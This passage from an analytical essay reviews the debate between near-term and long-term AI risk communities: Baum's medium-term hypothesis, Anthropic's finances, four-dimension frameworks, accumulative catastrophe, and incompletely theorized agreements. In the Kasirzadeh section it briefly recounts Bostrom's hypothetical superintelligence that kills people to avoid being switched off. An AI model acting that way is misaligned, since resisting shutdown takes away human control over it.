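- long-term community: exp(−(*T* − *t*)/*b*)

Near-term interest starts at 1 and fades. Long-term interest grows until it reaches 1 when human-level AI arrives. The constants *a* and *b* are numbers of years that express how gradually each interest changes. A community cares about a given year if its interest is at least some threshold θ. The near-term community therefore cares until year *a* ln(1/θ), and the long-term community starts to care in year *T* − *b* ln(1/θ). Both care at some time only if the long-term community starts before the near-term community stops, or at the same moment. This requires

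*T* ≤ (*a* + *b*) ln(1/θ).

With *a* = 5, *b* = 8 and θ = 0.3, the limit is about 15.7 years.

| Years until human-level AI | Near-term community cares until | Long-term community cares from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | year 6.0 | year 0.4 | both care from year 0.4 to year 6.0 |
| 30 | year 6.0 | year 20.4 | dead zone from year 6.0 to year 20.4 |

The limit depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured. Lowering θ from 0.3 to 0.1, so that a weaker interest counts as caring, raises the limit to about 29.9 years. If human-level AI is 30 years away, this shrinks the dead zone from more than 14 years to less than a month. Continuity increases both *a* and *b*, because when AI changes slowly, near-term concerns stay recognisable for longer and early choices have more influence on the final system. The limit depends on *a* and *b* only through their sum, so someone trying to bridge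 the two communities could gain as much by persuading either one to take a longer view.

### Governance institutions

Baum applied the hypothesis to four areas of policy, and six years of events now allow a partial check of each.

Baum found strong support in governance institutions, because they last. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are still the same countries as after the Second World War, although they arguably no longer match the distribution of power. Governments were setting up AI institutions when Baum was writing, so their choices could persist until human-level AI arrives. His main example was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France had proposed. He compared it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which dates from 1988 and was still important. Early documents on GPAI covered privacy, trust, human rights and the future of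 work, with no sign of interest in human-level AI. Baum thought this could change if people who cared about the long term took part.

The partnership still exists, but it now operates under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, rather than independently. The partnership had 44 member countries when South Korea and Singapore chaired its council in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Okaz's report on Saudi Arabia's accession, *السعودية تنضم إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the number as 46, and Egypt has since joined, according to Sada El-Balad's *مصر تنضم رسميا إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

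Growing membership of the Global Partnership on AI is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems. tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI* reported that the Croatian government had approved an application to join, and that joining was one of the conditions for entering the OECD. New members pay 20,000 euros a year. A government might pay that to get closer to OECD membership, even if it expected little from the partnership itself.

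The partnership's work shows only faint signs of long-term issues. *Inside AI risk management* appeared on a website that carries the partnership's logo beside the OECD's. The site has a section called "AI Futures" and a reporting scheme for organisations that develop advanced AI, but most of its other topics, such as privacy, health and the future of work, would have fitted the original documents. Baum was right that the institution would last, but his hypothesis also requires it to affect how people build human-level AI, and lasting does not guarantee that.

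### Collective action

A collective action problem arises when each developer's interest conflicts with the developers' collective interest. In the long-term version, developers neglect safety to reach a milestone first, while in the near-term version, countries compete to build military AI. Baum considered three kinds of solution familiar from social science. He found the support for his hypothesis ambiguous.

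Government regulation could work, but he thought nations would not accept an intrusive global regime and might not agree even to a modest treaty. Private ownership protects a forest or a fishery because an owner can charge for access and wants the resource to last, but it is hard to restrict access to software in this way. The factories that make advanced chips are few and easy to find, so chip makers could in principle demand that their customers cooperate. But most of the benefit would go to other people, so the chip makers would have little reason to insist. The last possibility was for developers to organise themselves, as in the Partnership on AI, an association that promotes ethical principles and whose members included Amnesty International and the Chinese company Baidu.

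In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The following month, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. After reading it closely, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company would let outside evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The theory of collective action predicts this reluctance, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and may not make the world any safer.

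The prospectus also supports Baum's doubts about hardware. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), this includes roughly $161 billion with the chip company Broadcom and $121 billion with Google. These suppliers could slow AI development by selling less computing power, but they would lose enormous sales.

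The collective action problem has persisted, as Baum expected. It is less clear that both communities care about it for the same period. Amodei's reason for slowing down is that models may soon reach critical levels of capability. Someone who thinks long-term fears already get too much attention may not want a pause for that reason, even if she would welcome more time to deal with discrimination or job losses.

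### Corporate development and profit

In the corporate area, Baum used a term he introduced in 2017, "AGI profit–R&D synergy", for cases where research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) also "delivers short-term profits". If this synergy exists, every step towards human-level AI earns money, and a government that wants to slow the work has to oppose a profitable industry. Otherwise, a company has to fund the research from other income or patient investors, and may give up. In 2020 Baum considered it an open question whether the synergy exists.

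Anthropic's accounts now provide much of the answer. The company sells access to Claude, a family of general-purpose models, and most of what customers pay depends on how much they use the models. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
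| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), its third-quarter loss had two main causes. The company bought $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made a profit. The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, came mostly from an accounting adjustment that reflected the company's rising value.

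General-purpose AI has therefore earned very large revenues before human-level AI, assuming no current system is already human-level. Lasting profit is less certain. An analyst quoted by Hindustan Times expected Anthropic to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* contrasts its small profit with deepening losses at OpenAI. On a strict reading of Baum's definition, the synergy has appeared only briefly. But Baum was worried about incentives, and expected profits also create them. Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in November 2026, a record for a first public offering according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

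The synergy also requires that the work that makes money be a step towards human-level AI. The evidence for this is suggestive. Programmers are among Claude's customers, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, so the same product brings in revenue and helps to build its successors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. However, writing code is only part of research, and a critic who believes that present methods will never produce general intelligence can accept all of this evidence and still deny the synergy.

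The same finances matter to the near-term community. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported the company's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. A company that depends on growth has a financial reason both to be slow in finding such customers and to hurry towards more capable models. Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about loss of control could therefore both want to change how AI companies earn money. This makes the corporate area better support for Baum's hypothesis than it was when he wrote.

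Baum also suggested that AI companies might spread doubt about the dangers of their products to avoid regulation, as tobacco and oil companies had done. This looks less accurate, since Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to society", though Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down. Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose risks to investors, so a prospectus is a poor guide to what they tell legislators.

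### Militaries

Baum found support for his hypothesis in the military because armed forces plan over decades and some of their advisers had already examined human-level AI. He thought that the armed forces could argue for caution. One report for the US Department of Defense warned that modern AI systems might lack qualities such as reliability, maintainability and accountability. Baum added that caution depends on peace. He cites Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research, who was asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons and replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" Schuette was referring to the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, after which the country immediately abandoned its opposition to unrestricted submarine warfare.

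In Baum's 2017 survey of AGI projects, those with military connections were mostly US academic groups that received grants from defence research agencies. By 2026 the US military was in dispute with Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Moran reports that the company clashed with the Pentagon over agreements on military use, and Nolan found that the risks it disclosed to investors included a continuing legal fight with the Department of War.

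This confirms that the military is involved with general-purpose AI well before human-level AI exists. The two communities could also find common ground on military use, since its terms affect which weapons a government can build now and who will control more capable systems later. The dispute is some evidence against Baum's hope that armed forces would urge restraint on developers, but it involves only one company and is not enough to refute that hope.

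### How long the medium term might last

The worked example depends entirely on when human-level AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. Baum compared four surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates ranged from quite soon to much later. He doubted whether the respondents, mostly computer scientists, had any special knowledge of the question.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive still varied widely in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported an April and May survey in which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with a record of accurate forecasting. In July, the estimate for the first general AI system on the forecasting website Metaculus was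 October 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would make early dates more likely if it continues.

Definitions explain some of the gap. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a stricter standard than Baum's. Even so, the disagreement is large enough to reverse the example's result: both communities care throughout if human-level AI is 6 years away, but there is a dead zone from year 6.0 to year 14.4 if it is 24 years away. Disagreement about dates was part of the original dispute, and it will also lead people to disagree about whether the medium term offers any common ground.

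### When the medium term disappears

A more basic problem is that the definitions may leave no medium term. If existing techniques can reach human-level AI with more computing power and engineering, no major breakthrough is needed, and human-level AI counts as near-term once developers have a clear path to it. It also counts as long-term because it has human-level general intelligence. Every weaker system on the way there is near-term too. No AI is then medium-term, so the hypothesis is false because there is no period to which it could apply.

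Baum came close to noticing this problem. He wrote that the earliest estimates for human-level AI might fall within the near term, but he treated this as a blurring of dates that resulted from defining near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability. The problem is easier to see in the summary of the paper by GCRI, the institute he directs, which defines near-term AI to include whatever "could readily be developed with existing techniques, such as deep learning". Many people who expect human-level AI soon expect it to come from deep learning, so it could count as near-term AI under this definition.

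Baum wanted to find subjects that matter to both communities, but his definitions can rule out a medium term exactly when such subjects are most plentiful. The proposal would then fail even though the two communities had more in common than he had hoped. Both would have reason to study the same systems, built by the same companies, without needing an intermediate period.

Parson and colleagues' version avoids the problem because its boundaries depend on how widely people use AI and whether they still control it. An AI system that coordinated an industry under human direction would be medium-term whether or not building it required a breakthrough. But someone must judge how much control is enough. When Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and employees direct the work, people are still in charge in Parson and colleagues' sense, though it would be hard to say what share of the decisions Claude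 could make before that stopped being true.

### The missing survey

Baum did not test the empirical form of the hypothesis, and said that consulting the two communities was important but outside the scope of his paper. The audiences he thanks for their comments were at his own institute and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. His early listeners therefore probably included more long-term researchers than people who worked on discrimination or labour.

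The 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers cannot fill the gap, because it measured how much priority they thought safety should have, and most of them were not strongly tied to either community. A suitable survey would recruit people from both communities and show them the same medium-term cases, such as a court system that relies on AI for most of its rulings. Respondents would say how important each case is and why, and whether they would give up any of their present work to study it. The last answer matters most, because respondents can call a subject important without giving anything up.

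## Breaking up the near-term and long-term distinction

Baum kept the terms "near-term" and "long-term" and looked for a subject between them. Other researchers thought the terms were part of the problem because they made the two sets of issues look more separate than they are.

### How present issues connect to future ones

In the two-page comment *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split between the two camps a mistake. The new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had invited the comment, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group that ÓhÉigeartaigh directed.

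They argue that the research directions, policies and collaborations people choose now could significantly affect what happens much later. The long-term community therefore has reason to take present issues seriously, much as Baum had argued that near-term problems would prepare governments for later ones. In return, the near-term community could use the long-term community's forecasts and its planning for events that may never happen.

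This is a fairer exchange than Baum's 2018 plan, in which the main benefit to the long-term community was that some near-term researchers might eventually join it. But the argument is weaker on the benefit to the near-term community. Present decisions affect later ones whether or not anyone foresees how, but the near-term community gains only if the forecasts are good, and forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades. These connections also don't show how much attention each issue deserves. Someone who cares only about extinction could accept all of them and still support only the present work that does most to prevent extinction, which might not include work on biased sentencing.

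### Four dimensions in place of two labels

In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", finding that researchers used them to mean several different things, sometimes within a single definition. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, for example, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on when a problem occurs and the second on what AI can do, so a problem that today's AI will cause in 30 years fits neither. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also distinguished the two by certainty, describing longer-term concerns as "less certain".

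Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four choices that a researcher makes:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI or much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or possible effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study effects that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or mainly the very large ones.

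All four are matters of degree, and they are not fully independent. A researcher who wants to study very large effects may have to accept speculative questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone think "near-term" and "long-term" could literally refer to capabilities or to impacts, while certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing a subject. They quote the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that prioritizes risks from advanced AI, which appeals to extremity when it says that it is more interested, all else equal, in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply". Ng's remark about Mars appeals to certainty. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between these two motives may be a central cause of the divide.

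Baum's paper from the same year also separated the meanings of "near-term" and "long-term", identifying six, but he then chose among them and kept the labels. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to say which meaning they had in mind.

### The cases that the labels hide

Prunkl and Whittlestone placed research groups on a plot with capabilities on the horizontal axis and impacts on the vertical axis. The AI Now Institute is in the lower left corner because it studies the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford works mostly along the top, on the lasting effects of both current and advanced AI. The Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where Whittlestone worked, covers a much wider range. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research in the upper left, which covers the medium-to-long-term effects of near-to-medium-term systems.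 They chose this area mainly because other researchers had neglected it.

They did not rate individual cases on all four dimensions. A rough rating of three cases might look like this:

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software that wrongly flags black defendants | current | immediate | high, since auditors can measure the errors | serious for each defendant, but far short of a global catastrophe |
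| Lasting erosion of privacy | current | decades or more | mixed, since data collection is visible but its later effects are not | possibly whole societies |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | much more advanced | possibly permanent | low | possibly all of humanity |

The first and last cases are near opposite ends of every dimension, so the old labels describe them well. The two communities have mostly argued about cases like these. Erosion of privacy is harder to classify. Current systems cause it, but the worst effects might come only after people have grown up without expecting privacy and no longer object when a government reads their messages. A near-term researcher might deal with each data breach as it happens, while a long-term researcher might ignore the subject because it involves no advanced AI.

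Even sentencing software belongs partly outside the lower left. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. If courts train new software on decisions that older software influenced, an error made today could still affect defendants in 20 years.

Prunkl and Whittlestone ask such questions without answering them, and a sceptic in the long-term community could reply that "lasting" is vague. An effect that lasts 50 years is long-term to most people, but not to someone who thinks in thousands or millions of years. A change in attitudes to personal data seems unlikely to have effects that last that long on its own, but it might if a government used the data to find all its opponents early and so kept itself in power indefinitely. Military AI could also have permanent effects without reaching human-level intelligence.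 For example, a country whose AI could locate another country's hidden nuclear missiles might be tempted to strike first. The upper left of the plot therefore contains some subjects that matter even to people who think on the longest timescales, though privacy is among them only if it leads to something more extreme.

The impacts dimension also combines when an effect begins with how long it lasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone listed these separately when they described the confusion over "near-term" and "long-term", but they did not keep them apart in their four dimensions. Suppose people lose control of an advanced system in 2030 and never regain it. A single axis cannot show both that the effect starts soon, which would put it near the bottom of the plot, and that it is permanent, which would put it at the top. This problem matters more now that some forecasters expect human-level AI by the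 early 2030s, because the outcome they fear most would be both imminent and permanent.

### Beliefs behind the priorities

Two researchers can agree on where a case belongs and still disagree about whether to work on it. Prunkl and Whittlestone trace such differences partly to normative beliefs, such as whether researchers have a special obligation to people alive today and whether to help the worst off in society first. Other differences come from empirical beliefs. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly, or in sudden jumps, has reason to prepare now for much more capable systems, while someone who expects slow progress may think there is time to solve present problems first. Researchers also disagree about how severe each problem is and how far anyone can predict or influence the future.

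Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that someone who puts the worst off first is likely to work on global fairness or social justice, whatever they think about certainty and extremity. This may well be true of most such people, but the value doesn't require it. Someone who holds it and thinks advanced AI could create a lasting tyranny might count the future victims among the worst off people of all, and so have an egalitarian reason to work on long-term risk. What researchers choose to study therefore depends on their beliefs about the facts as well as their values.

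They therefore asked researchers to say what they mean by "near-term" or "long-term", to state the assumptions behind their priorities, and to try to understand the assumptions of people with different priorities. They praised Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for stating its focus on extreme risks, but thought he could have explained the choice further. They also suggested that conferences and journals could hold debates about such assumptions. A later article, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), does something similar in print by reconstructing the sceptics' arguments and assessing them one by one.

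### A window of 5 to 15 years

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an undated essay that cites nothing later than 2020, criticizes how both communities work. Near-term researchers react to mistakes that are already public, such as racial bias in parole ratings or the breaches of patient data that followed DeepMind's collaboration with the Royal Free Hospital in Britain. As AI enters more important areas of society, fixing mistakes afterwards becomes less feasible. Long-term researchers' worries about human-level AI, by contrast, are abstract and give little guidance on what to do with today's systems.

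The essay calls this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, the same tension between knowing too little and acting too late that led Parson and colleagues to study the middle range. The essay proposes studying where current research could lead over the next 5 to 15 years, with the aim of finding a "sweet spot" in which the effects are close enough to prepare for but not yet entrenched.

Finding it would require new methods. AI researchers know what the technology might become able to do, and people in affected fields know what it could change there. Existing ways of exploring the future tend to favour either deep expertise or wide participation, and according to the essay, none combines the two well.

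However, the dilemma does not imply that a sweet spot exists. Companies might come to depend on a technology before anyone can predict its effects, leaving no good moment to act. The essay also replaces two vague periods with a third, defined by dates. The dates make its definition easier to apply than Baum's, but the period would also include human-level AI if that arrives within 15 years. Researchers would then still have to decide how much of their "mid-term" work should deal with human-level AI.

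### Catastrophe by accumulation

Prunkl and Whittlestone did not settle how current systems might cause irreversible harm. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposed a way this could happen and developed it into an account of how human civilisation might collapse.

Most writing on existential risk assumes what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently cripples its potential. The usual example is Bostrom's superintelligent machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, and turns their bodies into paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

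A superintelligent system is a single source of harm that can reach almost everything, and each gain in resources makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems each damage one part of society, and the damage combines. One of Kasirzadeh's examples is a political feedback loop in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. At some threshold, gradual change becomes sudden.

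She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people who know they are being watched keep quiet. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots follow. There is no coordinated response, because governments are too busy with their own crises and their citizens are too distrustful. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

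To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a collapse without recovery. She also writes that a modest disturbance could be enough to cause collapse once society has become fragile. But the cyberattack in her scenario blacks out parts of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario does little to show how much the earlier damage contributed.

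Kasirzadeh responds to the complaint that such a process is too complicated to predict by arguing that the complexity makes the account more realistic, and that it calls for monitoring and for computer simulations of how the disruptions interact. Until someone runs those simulations, the hypothesis is a coherent possibility of unknown probability. She says there is no inherent reason to find it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis, which is fair, since writers often defend the decisive hypothesis with thought experiments too.

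The two hypotheses call for different kinds of government action. She argues that decisive risks need central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks need many regulators, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. She reasonably wants both, but a government with a limited budget would have to divide it between them. Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* draws heavily on the distinction to argue that AI safety debates need to consider a wider range of ways an existential threat could arise.

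The accumulative hypothesis offers more to people focused on existential risk than to people focused on present harms. Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, said that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI's present harms. He did not consider hers "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of them might be, and Hinton would have a new reason to care about them. Gebru doesn't need that reason, because the harms are already happening to people. Accepting it might even hurt her cause, since Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and anyone who ranked harms by their contribution to collapse could put wrongly imprisoned defendants near the bottom.

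### Both kinds of risk on one chart

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, saw some merit in Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's search for common ground, but preferred a method from business. Risk managers often plot all the dangers to an organisation on one chart by likelihood and impact. On a sample chart for society, Sætra and Danaher tentatively rated extinction caused by runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in overall impact.

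Sætra and Danaher then apply the principles that the effort spent on a risk should be proportionate to its size and that an organisation should plan its responses to different risks together. They compare the AI debate to a meeting at a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a polluting business can survive in the long run. Competent managers would see that both are right and plan for both. They also describe an intermediate case in which a society gradually loses control of its water and electricity supply as these come to rely on AI. This is more remote than bias in public services but less remote than a machine that deliberately poisons the water.

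Putting a risk on the chart does not commit anyone to reducing it, because an organisation can also tolerate the risk, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. This is the most useful part of their proposal for a near-term researcher who fears that any discussion of extinction will divert money. She can agree to discuss extinction and then argue that society should tolerate the risk for now.

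But the chart cannot settle how large a risk is, because people disagree about the evidence for its likelihood and about how to value its impact. The simplest calculation multiplies the probability of an event by the number of deaths it would cause. If 8 billion people are alive, a 1 in 10 chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, while a 1 in a million chance means 8,000. There is no record of past extinctions by AI to help choose between such estimates. Someone who also counts the people who would otherwise have been born will get a much higher figure either way, and someone who cares about discrimination will object that deaths are the wrong thing to count.

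Sætra and Danaher recognise that some people reject the exercise altogether. They distinguish evaluating a particular risk from the politics of discussing it, because choosing which risks to assess already favours some people's perspectives. They admit that critics who suspect the long-term community of a sinister agenda are unlikely to fill in a chart with its members. Their method best suits people who already trust one another's motives, and the most bitter disputes are probably not between those people.

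### Misunderstandings and real disagreements

Etzioni's misreading of Bostrom is the strongest example in favor of clearer terms, because distinguishing when superintelligence might arrive from how dangerous it might be exposes his mistake. However, Dafoe and Russell pointed out the mistake in 2016 without new terms, and the two sides still disagreed about whether useful work could begin yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone cover that question only in their separate discussion of empirical beliefs, not in their four dimensions, which is a good reason not to use the dimensions without the beliefs.

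Crawford's complaint about whose dangers get attention did not come from misreading anyone's forecast. If everyone adopted Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, she could state it more precisely, but she would still have just as much reason to make it.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's main evidence that the labels fuel conflict is the Etzioni exchange, but a single example cannot show how much of the wider dispute comes from misunderstanding. The communities were still quarrelling publicly in 2023, after the shift to "AI ethics" and "AI safety". This is not a fair test of Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to be more specific, because the communities had only swapped one pair of labels for another.

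The dispute between the near-term and long-term communities can continue even after the distinction is dropped. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI – not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously, and argue that extreme positions undermine effective governance. They accept that the long term matters, but disagree with much of the long-term community about which accounts of it deserve attention.

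Vague language can also be useful. Etzioni and Yudkowsky could both sign the 2015 open letter because they did not have to rank its topics. Fewer people would probably have signed if they had needed to state a probability of extinction and how much future people count, as they might in a careful research paper. Researchers benefit from knowing exactly where they disagree, because they can then look for evidence on that point, but people who want a government to act may do better not to raise some of those questions.

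## Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a panel of judges can decide a case even if its members have different ideas of justice. In 2021 two AI policy researchers, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that the near-term and long-term communities similarly agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them.

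### How judges agree without a theory

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that people in a legal system often reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on a result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper theory. In one of his examples, one person wants to protect endangered species because humans have obligations to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure species might provide a medicine. All three can support the same law. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, suggests that people who can't agree on an abstract principle move to something more specific.

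The US Sentencing Commission was a harder case. Its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but no evidence linked small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission dropped both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

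This allowed the guidelines to be written, but Sunstein concedes that they may have incorporated ignorance, confusion or prejudice. Near-term researchers make a similar complaint about software that learns from past court decisions. An agreement may be easy to reach because it leaves an existing injustice in place.

Sunstein also uses the term for agreements at other levels. People may share a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as when they all favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. They may share a middle-level rule, for example that government can restrict speech only if it poses a clear and present danger, but disagree about both the philosophy behind it and the cases it covers. Sunstein is mainly interested in agreements on particular results. He later wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) that abstract agreements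 are crucial to making a constitution and particular ones to living under it.

Abstract agreements leave some decisions for later. US legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving other people to decide what those words meant. Baum's rule to choose the more beneficial AI design would similarly leave people to decide what "beneficial" means.

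Sunstein sees several advantages in leaving theory out. Judges who lose an argument about one case have not had their whole philosophy rejected, and may win the next one. Judges also show respect for their colleagues by not needlessly attacking their deepest commitments. These advantages carry over well to AI, where a researcher can support a rule on audits without having to say that extinction is a fantasy or that biased sentencing is trivial.

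However, unlike judges, who have to decide the case in front of them, campaigners can refuse a deal. Sunstein himself notes that democratic politics has no taboo on invoking deep principles, and that the women's and environmental movements both drew on them. Crawford appeals to such a principle when she asks whose dangers count. A campaigner who thinks she can win the public over to her principle may do better to argue for it than to set it aside.

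### Rawls and changes in power

Stix and Maas compare Sunstein's idea to the "overlapping consensus" of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could stay united when its citizens would never agree about the meaning and purpose of life. He proposed a shared conception of justice for society's main institutions, which people with opposing doctrines would each accept on their own moral grounds. In his example, one citizen supports basic liberties because her religion teaches toleration, another because he follows the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a third because the political values seem sufficient without any wider doctrine.

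Sunstein calls the two ideas related but "far from the same". Rawls is more interested in people who disagree about particular questions but can agree on abstractions, and Sunstein is more interested in the reverse. Both approaches have followers in AI policy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start with abstractions. They name two broad prerequisites for benefiting from AI: a society where humans keep meaningful agency and a stable global security order. They hope to turn polarised debates towards concrete strategies for achieving both.

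Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, such as a treaty that two hostile states observe only while it suits them both. He distinguishes them by whether the agreement would survive a shift in power. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress false doctrine, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to the agreement even if their own group came to dominate, because they believe in it.

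Suppose both AI communities support a law that requires audits for discrimination and for dangerous capabilities. Later, the long-term community gains enough influence to write the law alone. Members who also think discrimination is wrong would keep the whole law, but members who accepted the discrimination audits only to win near-term support might drop them. In the same position, the near-term community would face a similar temptation to drop the audits for dangerous capabilities. An incompletely theorized agreement doesn't have to pass Rawls's test of surviving such a shift in power, which makes it easier to reach but possibly less stable. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) challenges Rawls's low opinion of cooperation from self-interest, so even a plain bargain between the communities might last longer than he would expect.

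### Two conditions and a closing window

According to Stix and Maas, an incompletely theorized agreement is useful when a disagreement looks intractable and people urgently need to address a shared practical problem. A disagreement can count as intractable even if somebody will eventually resolve it, as long as no answer is likely soon or the people involved lack the time to work through the arguments.

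The AI dispute meets this condition fairly well. Researchers disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about timelines. Stix and Maas give the example of failures in present systems, which some researchers see as small demonstrations of how a far more capable system might pursue the wrong goal. Others think nobody can extrapolate that far, so collecting more such failures will not settle the disagreement.

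The case for urgency is that AI policy was still a young field in 2021, and people could still choose how to describe its problems and what kinds of rules to use. Stix and Maas expected these choices to become harder to change as public perceptions and commercial interests took shape. They also thought the political mood might become less favourable, or that other groups might organise faster around less beneficial ideas, such as an AI arms race between nations. If the two communities quarrelled in public, policymakers might see them as competing interest groups and discount what both said.

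Stix and Maas present both the urgency and the intractability as assumptions that others could contest. The window argument can also count against quick agreement, because if early choices are hard to reverse, a weak policy agreed in haste could last as long as a good one. Stix and Maas recognise a version of this risk, that agreeing quickly on policy X might cut short a conversation that would have led both communities to prefer policy Y.

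### Whether unity brings influence

In their proposal, Stix and Maas assume that a community influences policy significantly more when it is united than when it is split into subgroups. They support this assumption with three episodes from the history of technology.

Stix and Maas use nanotechnology as their example of division. In 2003 the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly about whether anyone could build machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule. Scholars who studied the episode argue that the media turned complicated uncertainties into a polarised controversy, which then influenced policy and research agendas. Stix and Maas see this as a missed opportunity to interest politicians in responsible development.

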